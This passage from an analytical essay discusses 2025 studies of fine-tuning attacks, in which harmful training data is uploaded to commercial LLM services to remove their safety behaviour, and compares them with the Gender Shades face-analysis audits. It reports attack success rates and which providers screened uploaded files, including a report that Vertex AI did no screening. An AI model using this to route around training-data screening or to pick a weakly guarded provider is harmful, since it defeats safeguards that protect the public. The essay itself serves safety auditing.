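The most likely explanation for the 2025 studies is that most of the teams wanted to show that a kind of attack could work, rather than to compare safeguards. Testing one commercial service is enough to show that. Zhan and colleagues wrote that others could easily adapt their method to other models, and Pelrine and colleagues noted that their attacks did not depend on any details of GPT-4. If an attack exploits something common to all fine-tuning, repeating it at a second company may seem to add little.

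When researchers wanted broader evidence, they usually turned to open-weight models. Five of the nine teams attacked at least one. Open-weight models let researchers control the training and vary one factor at a time. This suited *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, a study of whether larger models are easier to corrupt. But such experiments leave out the provider's safeguards, so they can't replace tests of a second service.

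Academic rewards probably reinforce this pattern. Researchers often get more recognition for a new attack than for repeating an old one at another company. Nobody in the nine studies gives this as a motive, but the way they present their work is consistent with it. Xie and colleagues, for example, describe their attack as the first of its kind and compare it with five earlier types of training data on all ten models to show which attack works best.

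This approach can also leave conflicting results unexplained. They report success rates above 96% for openly harmful data on all five OpenAI models, including 98.9% on GPT-4o, but earlier the same year Kazdan and colleagues listed their own openly harmful data for GPT-4o as blocked. The datasets were different, and OpenAI's screening may have changed between the tests, but success rates alone can't show whether either explains the conflict. A study of the safeguards would have recorded when each team uploaded each file and how the service responded.

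Comparisons can still bring recognition. Wu and colleagues presented theirs as a new contribution, and one of the best-known audits in AI compared commercial products.

### What the face-analysis audits gained by comparing

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. It used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and grouped the results by gender and skin tone. Every service made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women, with error rates of up to 34.7%, compared with at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

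Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* after all three companies had released new versions. They also added Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, to the test.

| Service | In the original audit | Errors for darker-skinned women, original audit | Errors for darker-skinned women, follow-up | Errors for all faces, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
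| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

The three audited companies reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. At the follow-up, the two unaudited companies, Amazon and Kairos, had rates like those of the audited companies in the original audit. This suggests that public comparison pushed companies to improve, but it isn't proof. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier, so they may have been improving too, and the researchers did not choose at random which companies to audit first.

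Testing several companies also made it harder for any of them to dismiss a poor result as unavoidable. Microsoft's 1.5% error rate in the follow-up showed that Amazon's 31.4% was not due to a basic limit of the technology. The fine-tuning studies similarly show that OpenAI and Amazon both screened training data in 2025, which makes it difficult to argue that Google could not have done so on Vertex AI.

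The changes at these companies faintly resemble those in the face-analysis audits, but the evidence that outside testing caused the difference between providers is much weaker. OpenAI, the most frequently tested provider, began rejecting openly harmful files that it had once accepted, while the only published test of Vertex AI found no screening. However, OpenAI had announced its screening before the first attack study appeared, and there is no earlier test of Vertex AI to compare with.

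### Why the same method would not work for fine-tuning

Buolamwini and Gebru's photographs remained useful after publication. A face-analysis company could tune its product to do well on them, but it could not refuse to process them and count that as an improvement. A fine-tuning provider, by contrast, can block a published set of harmful files, and a retest with the same files will then show a perfect result even if the service still accepts new ones.

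A repeatable comparison would therefore need a fixed method for producing new files, and the files would have to stay private. A provider could keep the files it received, so the testers would need new ones for each round. They would submit these to every provider at about the same time, along with similar harmless files to measure false rejections. This is more work than sending the same photographs to five companies, and readers would have to trust the testers more because they couldn't inspect all the data.

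Fine-tuning tests are also harder to measure than tests of face-analysis services, which return answers that are either right or wrong. A fine-tuning test produces a decision about the file, perhaps a decision about the finished model, and then hundreds of answers that someone has to judge. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports that fine-tuning itself can make safety tests less consistent, so small differences between those judgments may not reappear when the test is repeated.

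### The case against ranking providers

Even with sound measurements, a ranking could mislead customers. A service that rejected every file would rank first for resistance to attack but be useless. Amazon's rejection of an ordinary dataset might help it in such a ranking but would frustrate a legitimate customer. Most customers don't intend to attack anything, but they need to know whether their own harmless data might weaken the model's refusals. A service could resist attacks well and still do badly on that. A list of the checks each service ran, with dates and rates of false rejection, would be more useful to them than a rank.

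A ranking could also send attackers to the weakest service. Murphy and colleagues publicly reported that Vertex AI did not screen training data. A determined attacker could have found this out by uploading one file, so the report probably gave them little help. It may have helped less persistent attackers, who would otherwise have tried OpenAI first and given up after a rejection.

The risk of naming a vulnerable company depends on whether it is warned before publication and acts on the warning. As in software security, testers could notify all the companies on the same day and publish on a fixed date. If a company had still not added a basic check by then, naming it would carry some risk, but its customers would have a good reason to know.
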